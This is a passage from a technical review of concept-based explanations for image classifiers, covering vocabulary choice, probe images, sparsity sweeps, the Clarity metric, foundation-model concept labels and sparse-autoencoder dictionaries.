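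Shi and colleagues trained another version of their model on captioned web images with SpLiCE's 15,000 general concepts, then tested it on new datasets without further training. It was 9 percentage points less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet and 26 points less accurate on birds. They suggest that the general vocabulary, despite its size, lacks some of the attributes that distinguish bird species.

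He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about vocabulary size in *V2C-CBM*. They report that their bottleneck model is not highly sensitive to it, even with lists of 20,000 or 30,000 common English words, many of them quite obscure. Their procedure probably explains this. V2C-CBM joins common words into phrases such as "white fur", then uses CLIP and a pool of unlabelled photographs to find the phrases that best match each class. It keeps a fixed number of the most frequent matches per class, however long the original list was, so it discards most of the candidates that a longer list adds. Ozdemir and Shi and their colleagues instead removed concepts from the model itself, so their results don't contradict this one.

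### Similar accuracy with different concepts

These experiments measure accuracy, agreement with CLIP or closeness of reconstruction, none of which shows whether the explanation has changed. Tests by He and colleagues on Food-101, a dataset of photographs of 101 dishes, show how large the difference can be. They split the 10,000 most common English words into those that can describe food and those that can't, then built one model from the full list and one from each part.

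| Vocabulary | Accuracy with 1 training image per class (%) | With 16 images per class (%) | With all training images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 words | 58.6 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Food words only | 50.2 | 87.7 | 92.4 |
| No food words | 29.7 | 83.2 | 86.3 |

The two partial vocabularies have no words in common, so the two models' explanations share no concepts. But with all the training data, the models differ in accuracy by only six points. A model with no words for food recognised 86 per cent of the dishes. V2C-CBM allows only positive weights that add up to 1, so the model couldn't have done this by subtracting one concept from another.

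With one training image per class, the gap grows to about 20 points. A model with so little data can't easily learn which unrelated words happen to go with each dish, so it relies more on concepts that match the class. Accuracy with few training images is therefore a more sensitive test of a vocabulary's relevance than accuracy with many.

Different bottleneck models can also have similar accuracy and very different explanations. On ImageNet, He and colleagues report accuracies of 84.1 per cent for V2C-CBM, 84.0 per cent for LaBo and 83.4 per cent for CDM, another model that uses concepts from GPT-3. For the class "hot pot", V2C-CBM's top concepts are "hot bowl", "hot dishes" and "red soup". LaBo's describe a round metal container with a handle and a lid with a knob. CDM's are "droopy lips and ears", "a game room" and "a small, pointed tail". He and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate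 the strengths of their own model, and the three models differ in method as well as vocabulary. But the examples still show that similar accuracy barely constrains which concepts appear.

Accuracy can improve while the concepts get worse. Ozdemir and colleagues increased the weight EZPC puts on agreement with CLIP, which they call λ but which is unrelated to sparsity, from 1 to 100. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 68.2 to 69.2 per cent, but irrelevant concepts began to appear among the top concepts for their example images.

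Models with the same vocabulary and almost the same accuracy can also use that vocabulary in different ways. In Shi and colleagues' model, the detector searches each training image only for the concepts that a language model listed for that image's class. One version of the model treats all other concepts as absent, and a second version ignores them during training. The two versions were 81.9 and 81.4 per cent accurate on ImageNet, but the second gave scores above 0.5 to an average of 106 more unsearched concepts per image than the first. When Shi and colleagues deleted the unsearched concepts, accuracy rose to 86.5 per cent in the first version and fell to 80.9 per cent in the second. The deletion requires knowing each image's class, so it works only as a diagnosis.

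An analyst may also change a vocabulary unintentionally. Shi and colleagues generated concepts for CIFAR-100 five times with the same language model and prompts. For each pair of lists, they matched concepts with a text similarity above 0.75 and divided the number of matches by the number of distinct concepts in the two lists combined. The average was 0.48. If the lists are equally long, about 65 per cent of the concepts in each have a match in the other. This measures overlap between the lists, not between the concepts that a fitted model would select from them. Explanations might overlap more than the lists do if the important concepts appear in every run, or less if the fit switches between near-synonyms.

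The researchers in these vocabulary experiments never counted how many active concepts two explanations of the same image or class share. Bhalla and colleagues did measure how close SpLiCE's active concepts are to the words in human captions, but two vocabularies could score equally well with different words. So a claim that a method is robust to the choice of vocabulary generally means that its performance is robust. In the lemon example, the fit improved slightly even though one of the two active concepts changed.

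### One classifier, two sets of probe images

Ramaswamy and colleagues did compare the concepts themselves, in an experiment that changed the probe images. They explained a single scene classifier, a ResNet-18 network trained on the 365 classes of a dataset called Places365. As probe images they used two of the collections in Broden: ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. They fitted the same type of ℓ1-penalised regression to each. These were the leading concepts for five of the ten scene classes that they picked at random:

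| Scene class | Concepts with ADE20k | Concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Hardware store | shelf, merchandise, pallet, videos, box | rope, shelves, box, bottle, pole |
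| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | mic, book, paper |

The ADE20k and Pascal explanations share exactly one leading concept for eight of the ten classes and none for the other two. In total, the ADE20k explanations contain 48 leading concepts and the Pascal explanations contain 45, with 8 in common.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found similar disagreement with NetDissect, which labels each neuron with the concept whose marked regions best overlap the areas where the neuron is highly active. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. One neuron was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and another was labeled "washer" with one dataset and "bicycle" with the other.

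A neuron might respond to both horses and pool tables, and then each label would be half right. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this and found that the other dataset's concept usually scored below 0.04, the normal threshold for assigning a label. A low score doesn't entirely rule out that the neuron responds to both, because NetDissect divides the area where the neuron and the concept overlap by the total area that either covers across the dataset. If a dataset contains few horses, "horse" will score low even for a neuron that responds to every one of them.

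They also trained concept activation vectors for 32 concepts, once with each dataset. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078 (an accompanying table gives 0.087). The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling", 0.086 for "box" and −0.024 for "rock". The vectors still classified well. Their average AUC, which is the probability of scoring a random image with the concept above a random image without it, was 92 per cent for ADE20k and 88 per cent for Pascal.

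Two vectors at nearly right angles can still give similar scores. Suppose a network's activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. The vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine similarity of zero, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98 because both depend almost entirely on the first axis. The low cosines are a more serious problem for TCAV, because a step along one vector for "rock" might raise the class score while a step along the other lowers it.

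### Separating the images from their labels

Replacing ADE20k with Pascal changes both the photographs and their labels, and the two changes can affect an explanation in different ways.

Some of the disagreement comes from naming. One explanation of the hardware store includes "shelf" and the other includes "shelves". NetDissect called one neuron "plant" with ADE20k and "potted plant" with Pascal, and called another "autobus" and "bus", respectively. These differences would largely disappear if both datasets used the same names. Other concepts may be missing because nobody labelled them. If Pascal has no label for "ice rink", the regression cannot use it to explain a hockey arena, just as if the analyst had deleted the term from the vocabulary.

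Other differences must have another cause. Both datasets have a label for "dog", but it appears in the explanation of corn fields only with Pascal. Dogs are in 12 per cent of Pascal's images, compared with 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. Frequency doesn't explain every case, though. Chairs are about equally common in the two datasets, at 16.7 per cent of ADE20k's images and 13.5 per cent of Pascal's, yet "chair" is a leading concept for legislative chambers only with ADE20k. Pascal may contain too few rooms resembling a legislative chamber for the regression to learn the link. The penalty could also contribute, because Ramaswamy and colleagues tuned it separately for each dataset.

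The concept activation vectors give the clearest evidence that the photographs matter, since the concept has the same name in both datasets. But two groups of annotators may have applied the name differently, and some of the disagreement may come from chance. Training two vectors on separate halves of ADE20k would show how much they differ by chance, since the type of photograph and the labelling would stay the same.

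Using CLIP to score the same list of phrases on both sets of images separates the two effects more cleanly. Piratla and colleagues tried this on the same scene-classification task with U-ACE, which shrinks the weights of concepts it can't measure reliably. Changing the probe images shifted U-ACE's explanations by 0.19 on their distance measure, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the competing methods. Changing the images therefore affects explanations even without new human labels, though the choice of method can roughly halve the effect.

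A small shift does not show that an explanation is correct. A method that gave every model the same explanation would have a shift of zero, and any method that shrinks its weights strongly will tend to be stable. A second test is therefore necessary. Piratla and colleagues also compared the explanations with ones built from human labels, and U-ACE did well on that test too.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images with a distribution similar to that of the classifier's training data. This makes sense if the aim is to describe how the classifier normally behaves. Images from a new hospital or a different country would be more relevant to an analyst who wants to know how the classifier will behave there, and any difference between the explanations from the two sets of images might also be useful. Readers need to know which kind of image was used, because the explanation describes the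 model's behaviour on that kind.

Images can also affect the vocabulary before anyone fits an explanation. V2C-CBM uses unlabelled photographs to choose its concepts, and He and colleagues varied the number of photographs from 1,000 to 200,000. Accuracy rose from 73.1 to 78.0 per cent on a dataset of textures and from 80.3 to 83.0 per cent on a dataset of birds.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

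Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the classifier recognises the bed and infers the room from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is plausible only if beds are easier to recognise than bedrooms. To test this, they fitted logistic regressions to the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 to predict each of Broden's concepts and each attribute in the bird dataset. They then compared the results with how well classifiers recognise the scenes and species that these concepts are supposed to explain.

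The comparison needs a correction for how common each concept is. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, is

precision = r b / (r b + f (1 − b)),

where r is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, f is its false positive rate and b is the base rate. A classifier with r = 0.8 and f = 0.01 has a precision of 92 per cent for a concept present in 12 per cent of images. For a scene class that makes up 1 in 365 images, the same classifier has a precision of 18 per cent. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore used a normalised average precision, which sets the same base rate for concepts and classes. They chose 1/365 for the scenes and 1/200 for the birds.

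In both cases the concepts were much harder to learn than the classes. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which were harder to recognise than a bathroom. The weight on "screen door" probably reflects other features that tend to appear in the same photographs, since the classifier is unlikely to identify bathrooms by first finding a screen door.

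The comparison is somewhat unfair to the concepts because the scene classifier's whole network was trained to recognise scenes, whereas each concept had only a linear classifier on features learned for a different task. A network trained specifically to find screen doors would do better. But concept explanations also depend on detecting concepts in the features of a network trained for something else, so the test resembles the conditions in which analysts use these vocabularies.

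Shi and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's concept scores match their names. For 60 random concepts from their bird model, they showed GPT-4o the highest-scoring images and a random group of images, without revealing which was which. GPT-4o judged that the concept matched the high-scoring images 67 per cent of the time and the random ones 31 per cent. Most of the scores therefore reflect their names to some degree, but a sizeable minority of concepts did not match even their highest-scoring images.

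Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using only concepts that are easy to learn. They describe this as necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient.

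## Experiments that vary the sparsity level

After choosing the vocabulary and the probe images, the analyst must decide how many concepts an explanation may use. Researchers usually study this choice with a sweep, refitting the model at several sparsity penalties and recording the accuracy at each. A sweep helps only if accuracy depends on the sparsity level, and on some tasks it hardly does.

### Sweeps scored by accuracy

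Bhalla and colleagues ran a sweep on SpLiCE with probes, which are linear classifiers trained on embeddings. They trained one kind of probe on the sparse embeddings and another on the original CLIP embeddings, then tested both on the sparse ones. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100:

| Active concepts per image | Probe trained on SpLiCE | Probe trained on CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
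| 6 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 23 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 117 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The CLIP probe also scored 0.97 on the original embeddings. On MIT States, a dataset of objects in different conditions, every result with 4, 7 or 27 active concepts was between 0.882 and 0.884.

Accuracy doesn't help in choosing the sparsity level here, because the probe is as accurate with 3 concepts as with 117. This doesn't show that three concepts describe the image, since SpLiCE's vocabulary probably includes most of the class names, and one of those is enough to identify the class. Many of the other concepts may describe the background, which isn't needed for classification.

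Zero-shot accuracy depends on the sparsity level. With 20 to 35 active concepts, it was 0.83 on VOC 2007, a dataset of everyday objects, compared with 0.92 for the original embeddings. The loss was 0.04 on Caltech-101 and at most 0.01 on two other datasets. With 512 active concepts, SpLiCE matched or slightly exceeded CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100, MIT States and ImageNet. But the embedding also has 512 entries, so even a meaningless vocabulary could probably reconstruct it well with that many active concepts.

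The two tests probably give different results because a probe learns from labelled images which directions separate the classes, whereas zero-shot classification relies on the text vectors of the class names. The CLIP probe lost at most a point on CIFAR-100 even though it was never trained on sparse embeddings, so it didn't need to adapt to them.

Bhalla and colleagues recommend about 10 to 30 active concepts per image. In their retrieval tests, which match images with captions, the best-performing vocabulary depended on the number of active concepts. SpLiCE's words did better than all the alternatives when explanations were short, but above 30 active concepts, a dictionary learned from images was slightly better at finding the image for a caption.

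Some newer sweeps measure more than accuracy. On five of six datasets, the model in *AnyBottle* (2026) used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear probe on the same learned dictionary, and its concepts were at least as consistent from image to image. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) reports that activating more units in a sparse autoencoder improves its coverage of a bottleneck model's concepts but weakens its geometric alignment with them. Neither result shows whether the active concepts are present in the image.

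### The Clarity study

Checking that requires human labels. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) varied the sparsity level on two datasets in which annotators had marked the attributes of each image. CUB, the dataset of 200 bird species used in earlier experiments, has its full list of 312 attributes here, such as "wing color black". SUN has 14,340 photographs of 700 kinds of scene and 102 attributes, a few of which, such as "stressful", are not visual. Panousis and Marcos used each dataset's attribute list as the vocabulary, so the annotations covered every concept that could become active.

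The concept scores were either CLIP's similarity between the image and the attribute's name, or the output of an attribute predictor, a linear layer trained on the human labels that takes CLIP's image embedding as input. With CLIP's ViT-B/16 variant, the average AUC on CUB was 0.54 for CLIP's own scores and 0.88 for the predictor, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On SUN, the figures were 0.75 and 0.95.

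Each model then selects concepts separately for each image. The score for a class is

Σ_m z_m w_m f_m,

where f_m is the image's score for concept m, w_m is the weight that links the concept to the class, and z_m is a gate between 0 and 1. A second linear layer computes the gates from the image embedding. Panousis and Marcos compared three ways to keep most gates closed:

- The ℓ1 version penalises the sum of the gates.
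- The ℓ0 version penalises the expected number of open gates. It uses a random approximation, because an exact count has no useful gradient for training.
- The Bernoulli version treats each gate as a weighted coin flip. It penalises departures from a prior in which a concept is active with probability 0.0001.

After training the gates, the researchers counted a concept as active if its gate exceeded a threshold τ, and retrained the class weights for each τ. The sparsity level therefore depends on both τ and the penalty. The gates learn only from class labels, so a gate can open for a concept that is absent from the image if that helps classification.

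Clarity is the harmonic mean of three quantities, averaged over images: sparsity (here the share of the vocabulary that is inactive), concept precision and classification accuracy. The harmonic mean is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and a single low value lowers it much more than it lowers an ordinary average. An image with no active concepts gets a precision of 0.

Clarity is the harmonic mean of sparsity, precision and accuracy. On CUB, the predictor-based Bernoulli model scores 0.962, 0.527 and 0.696 on these measures, which gives a Clarity of 0.69. The CLIP-based ℓ0 model scores 0.838, 0.148 and 0.766, which gives a Clarity of 0.32. The ordinary averages would be 0.73 and 0.58, a much smaller gap.

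These are the CUB results with ViT-B/16, at the threshold that gave each model its highest Clarity:

| Concept scores | Gates | Active concepts per image | Accuracy (%) | Concept precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ℓ1 | 6 | 58.7 | 0.181 | 0.36 |
| CLIP | ℓ0 | 51 | 76.6 | 0.148 | 0.32 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 14 | 69.7 | 0.196 | 0.40 |
| Predictor | ℓ1 | 23 | 71.2 | 0.444 | 0.63 |
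| Predictor | ℓ0 | 56 | 73.5 | 0.331 | 0.54 |
| Predictor | Bernoulli | 12 | 69.6 | 0.527 | 0.69 |

The most accurate model has the lowest precision. Annotators marked about a tenth of the 312 attributes as present in a typical image, so concepts picked at random would have a precision of about 0.10. The CLIP-based ℓ0 model's precision of 0.148 is not far above that.

On SUN, the CLIP-based ℓ0 model again had the highest accuracy, at 60.5 per cent, and the lowest precision, at 0.101. The predictor-based Bernoulli model had the highest Clarity, with an accuracy of 52.2 per cent and a precision of 0.327. Its precision was higher on CUB, at 0.527, but on both datasets it was about five times what random picks would give. The published figures imply that only about 7 of the 102 SUN attributes are present in a typical image, so a random pick is less likely to be correct than on CUB.

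A larger CLIP variant, ViT-L/14, raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points but changed precision by at most 0.03. Over five training runs of the CLIP-based Bernoulli model on CUB, the standard deviation of precision was below 0.01.

### Shorter explanations are usually more precise

The clearest sweep in the study uses a standard bottleneck model without gates, with the attribute predictor and ViT-L/14. A concept counts as active if its predicted probability exceeds τ.

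| Threshold τ | Active concepts per image | Concept precision | Accuracy (%) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 298 | 0.106 | 81.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 0.352 | 79.3 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 0.524 | 72.4 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.653 | 61.7 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.767 | 46.9 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.878 | 15.4 | 0.26 |

A higher threshold removes the least certain concepts first, so the remaining ones are more often right. Reducing the active concepts from 298 to 75 lowers accuracy by less than two points and more than triples precision. Choosing the threshold by accuracy alone would have kept almost all the concepts.

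The improvement in precision depends on how the concepts are scored. Panousis and Marcos also tested a Top-K model, which keeps the K highest-scoring concepts for each image. Reducing K from 64 to 4 raised precision from 0.38 to 0.80 with the trained predictor, but only from 0.14 to 0.22 with CLIP's scores. If the scores are a poor indicator of whether a concept is present, the top four concepts are not much more likely to be present than the next sixty.

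### Equal length and accuracy, different precision

With K set to 4, the two Top-K models gave equally long explanations and were almost equally accurate, at 22.6 per cent for the predictor and 21.7 per cent for CLIP. But about four in five of the predictor's concepts were present in the picture, compared with about one in five of CLIP's.

The two Bernoulli models in the first table differ in a similar way, at a more useful level of accuracy. Both classify about 70 per cent of the birds correctly, with 12 active concepts per image for the predictor-based model and 14 for the CLIP-based one. About six of the 12 are present in the image, compared with fewer than three of the 14. A stricter limit tends to raise a given model's precision, but two models with similar sparsity and accuracy can still differ widely in precision.

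The gates probably explain much of how the model can recognise birds so well from attribute scores that are barely better than guesses. With ViT-L/14, the 32 highest CLIP scores per image gave 43.2 per cent accuracy, while the Bernoulli gates reached 76.4 per cent with about 14 concepts. Both models use the same CLIP scores, so most of the extra 33 points presumably come from which concepts the gates select. The gates have direct access to the image embedding and learn from species labels, so the pattern of open gates can identify the species regardless of what the concepts are called, which is leakage through the selection instead of the scores.

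Gates also lower precision and raise accuracy when the scores are good. At a threshold of 0.7, the standard model has 10 active concepts, a precision of 0.77 and an accuracy of 46.9 per cent. The predictor-based Bernoulli model has 11 active concepts, a precision of 0.54 and an accuracy of 77.5 per cent. Panousis and Marcos use the term "flexibility" for this freedom to gain accuracy by departing from the concepts' meanings. The gated model has higher clarity, 0.72 compared with 0.58, but someone who wanted to check each concept against the photograph might reasonably prefer the standard model.

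Deleting low concept scores can sharply reduce accuracy. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues was 39.7 per cent accurate on CIFAR-100 at a budget of five effective concepts. Keeping only the highest concept scores for each image reduced this to 25.0 per cent. The paper presents the drop as evidence that its own model's active concepts are meaningful, but it shows only that the deleted scores carried class information. Precision would need a separate check.

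### Penalties on class weights and selection per image

Many bottleneck models penalise the class weights rather than using gates, so every photograph of a species shares one list of concepts. If "white belly" is on the list, it can appear in the explanation of a bird seen from behind. In *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2024) argue that this kind of penalty leaves too little flexibility for individual images. They also warn that a model that scores whole images may recognise an elephant and then activate "tusks" even if none are visible. Their model adds gates for small patches, and a detail can become active only if it belongs to a concept that is active for the whole image.

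To compare gated models with models that have only class weights, Panousis and Marcos needed a list of the concepts active for each image in the latter. They counted a concept as active if the absolute value of its score times its weight for the predicted class exceeded a threshold. They also replaced each model's usual vocabulary with the 312 CUB attributes. Post-Hoc CBM adds a concept layer to an already trained network, and Sparse-CBM is the model from *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models*. All these results use ViT-L/14 and the setting with the highest Clarity.

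| Model | Selection per image | Active concepts per image | Accuracy (%) | Concept precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Free CBM | no | 12 | 70.1 | 0.169 |
| Post-Hoc CBM | no | 52 | 55.5 | 0.109 |
| Sparse-CBM | no | 51 | 34.2 | 0.100 |
| CLIP scores, Top-32 | yes | 32 | 43.2 | 0.171 |
| CLIP scores, Bernoulli | yes | 14 | 76.4 | 0.183 |
| Predictor scores, Top-32 | yes | 32 | 60.7 | 0.547 |
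| Predictor scores, Bernoulli | yes | 11 | 77.5 | 0.538 |

Post-Hoc CBM and Sparse-CBM did about as well as random picks, and greater sparsity didn't help. Sparse-CBM's precision was 0.10 whether it had 309 active concepts or 8. At its strictest setting, precision fell to 0.02 because most images had no active concepts and were scored as zero. Panousis and Marcos tried several strengths and mixtures of the elastic net penalty for Post-Hoc CBM, and its precision stayed at around 0.10 to 0.11.

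They suggest that the low precision reflects a basic limitation of class-level penalties, which favour concepts that separate classes on average. Their results are at least as strong evidence that the concept scores are responsible. Label-Free CBM and the CLIP-based Bernoulli model both get concept information from CLIP and have explanations of similar length. Selecting concepts per image improved accuracy by six points, but precision rose only from 0.169 to 0.183. Replacing CLIP's scores with the trained predictor's raised precision to 0.538.

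Panousis and Marcos caution that the three class-level models may not perform at their best with a list of 312 attributes, because these models were designed for large, automatically generated vocabularies. They doubt that the smaller vocabulary explains all of the low precision, but testing this would require human labels for thousands of concepts.

### Limits of the Clarity score

Leaving concepts out of an explanation doesn't lower its precision, so a model that named one obvious attribute per bird could have perfect precision. The Clarity tables don't report how many attributes each model missed, but they allow a rough estimate because they include binary accuracy, the share of all present-or-absent judgements that are right. For the predictor-based models with ViT-B/16, the figures imply that the Bernoulli gates found about 20 per cent of the annotated attributes, the ℓ1 gates 32 per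 cent and the ℓ0 gates 59 per cent.

The earlier study by Panousis and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which does penalise omissions. It divides the number of concepts that are both active and annotated by the number that are active, annotated or both. The same rough calculation gives a Jaccard index of 0.17 for Bernoulli, 0.23 for ℓ1 and 0.27 for ℓ0, the reverse of their order by Clarity. The better measure depends on what the explanation is for. A few correct concepts may be enough to justify a classification, but a reader who assumes that concepts missing from the explanation are also absent from the picture would be wrong about most of the bird's attributes.

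Binary accuracy would be a poor replacement, because a model with no active concepts would score about 90 per cent, close to the predictor-based Bernoulli model's 90.1 per cent.

The sparsity term has little influence on Clarity. If that model had 51 active concepts instead of 12, with the same precision and accuracy, its Clarity would fall only from 0.69 to 0.66. The difference would be smaller with a larger vocabulary. Panousis and Marcos report that leaving sparsity out doesn't change their ranking of the models or how well Clarity tracks human readers' trust.

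Clarity also needs human labels for every image and concept, and any errors in the labels affect the measured precision. If an annotator overlooked a white belly, a model that correctly detects it gets a lower precision score. Panousis and Marcos describe the need for annotations as the main limitation. For vocabularies without labels, they propose approximating precision as future work, for example by looking for visual evidence of each concept or editing a feature out of the image to see whether the concept becomes inactive.

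### The quality of concept scores from foundation models

If poor concept scores limit precision at every sparsity level, the quality of the available scores matters. Debole and colleagues compared human labels with those from three foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data. The models were CLIP, the object detector Grounding DINO, and LLaVA, which answers questions about images. Each dataset had a fixed, human-annotated vocabulary, with 42 concepts for Shapes3d (computer-drawn objects), 39 for CelebA (celebrity portraits), and 112 for CUB.

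| Source of labels | Shapes3d: precision, recall | CelebA: precision, recall | CUB: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

Recall is the share of present concepts that a model finds. No source was best on every dataset. All three had trouble with the colours and shapes in Shapes3d, perhaps because the synthetic images are unlike the photographs they trained on. The bird results may be too favourable, because the prompt for LLaVA included the class name and LLaVA could have answered some questions from knowledge of the species. The detector's 0.97 is also well above the 72 per cent that Srivastava and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the averaging differed.

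Debole and colleagues then compared a standard bottleneck model trained on human labels with models that rely on foundation models. The table gives the class F1 score, which combines precision and recall, followed by the average AUC for the concepts.

| Model | Shapes3d: class F1, concept AUC | CelebA: class F1, concept AUC | CUB: class F1, concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.95, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.91 |
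| Label-Free CBM | 0.96, 0.31 | 0.99, 0.41 | 0.68, 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52, 0.24 | 0.98, 0.32 | 0.60, 0.79 |
| LaBo | 0.76, 0.31 | 0.97, 0.38 | 0.27, 0.25 |

On all three datasets, Label-Free CBM predicts the class about as well as the standard model, but its concept scores are far worse. The exact AUC values are hard to interpret because many are well below the 0.5 that random scores should give, so their ordering is probably more trustworthy. On CUB, VLG-CBM predicts the class somewhat less well than Label-Free CBM, but its concept scores are much better, presumably because the detector labels birds well.

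Label-Free CBM and VLG-CBM had a sparsity penalty on their class weights, while the standard model had none. The penalty evidently didn't make up for poor concept labels.

Class scores on CUB were lower than in the original papers, which used longer vocabularies of up to ten thousand concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that a longer vocabulary carries more information about the class even if its concepts are meaningless, which fits the results for random vocabularies.

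To measure leakage, they ranked the concepts from least to most correlated with the class, then trained two classifiers on the first few, one with the true concepts and one with the model's scores. They repeated this with more and more concepts. Leakage is the average amount by which the classifier trained on the model's scores does better, rescaled so that its maximum is 1. VLG-CBM had a leakage of 0.92 on CelebA, 0.06 on Shapes3d and 0.02 on CUB. The standard model had 0.41, 0.18 and 0.10, so training on human labels doesn't prevent leakage either. The low values on CUB may not be informative, because the true attributes already identify the species so well that the model's scores can add very little.

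In the journal version of the paper, Debole and colleagues argue against judging leakage by how sparse the class weights are. The number of non-zero weights depends partly on how the final layer was trained, which is unrelated to what the concept scores contain.

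## Vocabularies learned from the model's own activations

A concept score can be poor because the model's activations have no clear direction for that concept. An analyst can avoid this mismatch by first learning a set of directions from the activations and then naming them.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, treat the main ways of doing this as versions of one problem, dictionary learning. Each row of a matrix A is the activation vector of one input. The aim is to find a dictionary D of concept vectors and a table of weights Z that make

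‖A − ZDᵀ‖²

small. SpLiCE solves a similar problem, but its dictionary consists of word vectors that the analyst supplies, so only the weights are unknown. When both are unknown, the solution depends on the restrictions. K-means clustering allows one active concept per input. Principal component analysis requires concept vectors at right angles to each other. Non-negative matrix factorisation rules out negative numbers in both D and Z. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) limits the number of non-zero weights and uses a small network to compute them.

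### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder takes an activation vector a with d entries. Its encoder multiplies a by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative values with zero:

h = ReLU(W_E a + b)

The code h has one entry per unit, and there are often several times more units than entries in a. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, â = W_D h, in which each column of W_D is one unit's concept vector. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

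‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

over a large set of images, without labels or words. The usual recipe also fixes the length of every decoder vector. Otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the entries of h tiny and the decoder vectors long.

SpLiCE solves a new optimisation problem for each image, but a trained encoder computes the code in a single pass. A Top-K autoencoder keeps the K largest entries of h and sets the others to zero, so the analyst chooses the number of active units directly rather than through an ℓ1 penalty. Fel and colleagues found that autoencoders reconstructed the activations of four large vision models better than matrix factorisation did at the same sparsity.

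### Why the sparsity setting changes the concepts themselves

With a supplied word list, λ affects which words appear in an explanation but leaves their vectors alone. In an autoencoder, it also affects what the vectors are. Suppose a dataset has three equally common kinds of image, with activations (1, 0) for yellow objects that aren't fruit, (0, 1) for fruit that isn't yellow, and (1, 1) for lemons. The dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error depends on its size and on how many units may be active at once:

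| Units in the dictionary | Active units allowed | Best dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | yellow (1, 0) and fruit (0, 1), among others |
| 2 | 1 | yellow and a merged unit (0.53, 0.85), or fruit and a merged unit (0.85, 0.53) |
| 3 | 1 | yellow, fruit and lemon (0.71, 0.71) |

With two units and one active at a time, lemons have to share a unit with either the other fruit or the other yellow objects. Both groupings give the same error, so which one results may depend on the random starting point of training.

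A third unit represents lemons separately. The "yellow" unit then doesn't activate on lemons, although they are yellow. This is called absorption, where a specific concept takes over cases that a general one should also cover. An ℓ1 penalty encourages it because the weights for a lemon sum to 2 with "yellow" and "fruit" but only 1.41 with a lemon unit. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention an example from language models, in which a unit for words starting with L may not activate on "lion" if "lion" has its own unit. Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to limit absorption by training nested dictionaries. The smallest dictionary must rebuild the activations on its own, which favours general concepts.

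Allowing too many active units causes a different problem. If both units in a two-unit dictionary may be active, vectors along (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) also reconstruct every image perfectly, but both units then respond to a plain yellow object. A Top-K autoencoder's loss is the same for this mixed pair as for the clean pair, (1, 0) and (0, 1). An ℓ1 penalty favors the clean pair because it represents a yellow object with a total weight of 1, compared with 1.27 for the mixed pair.

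### Discover-then-Name

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (*Discover-then-Name*, 2024) built a concept bottleneck model this way. They trained an autoencoder with an ℓ1 sparsity penalty on CLIP's image embeddings of CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, without using the captions. For CLIP's ResNet-50 variant, the autoencoder had 8,192 units. From the 20,000 most common English words, they named each unit after the one whose CLIP text vector had the highest cosine similarity with the unit's decoder vector. For each classification task, they then trained a linear layer on the unit activations, with a second ℓ1 penalty on its weights.

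The model used the same set of concepts for four datasets. With ResNet-50, it reached 72.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3 per cent for a linear classifier on the original embeddings and 67.5 per cent for the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues. On the scene dataset Places365, it matched the linear classifier at about 53.5 per cent.

A final layer that can use many units can closely approximate a linear classifier whatever the units mean, as with random concepts, so high accuracy is not surprising in that case. Rao and colleagues therefore also measured sparsity by counting the concepts needed to reach 90 per cent of an image's original class score. They report that models with very few concepts per decision lost only a little accuracy.

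The result is less favourable under a stricter count, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) define in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score multiplied by its weight. NCC is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions make up 95 per cent of the total, averaged over images and classes. At an NCC of 5, the Discover-then-Name model with ResNet-50 was 46.7 per cent accurate on ImageNet.

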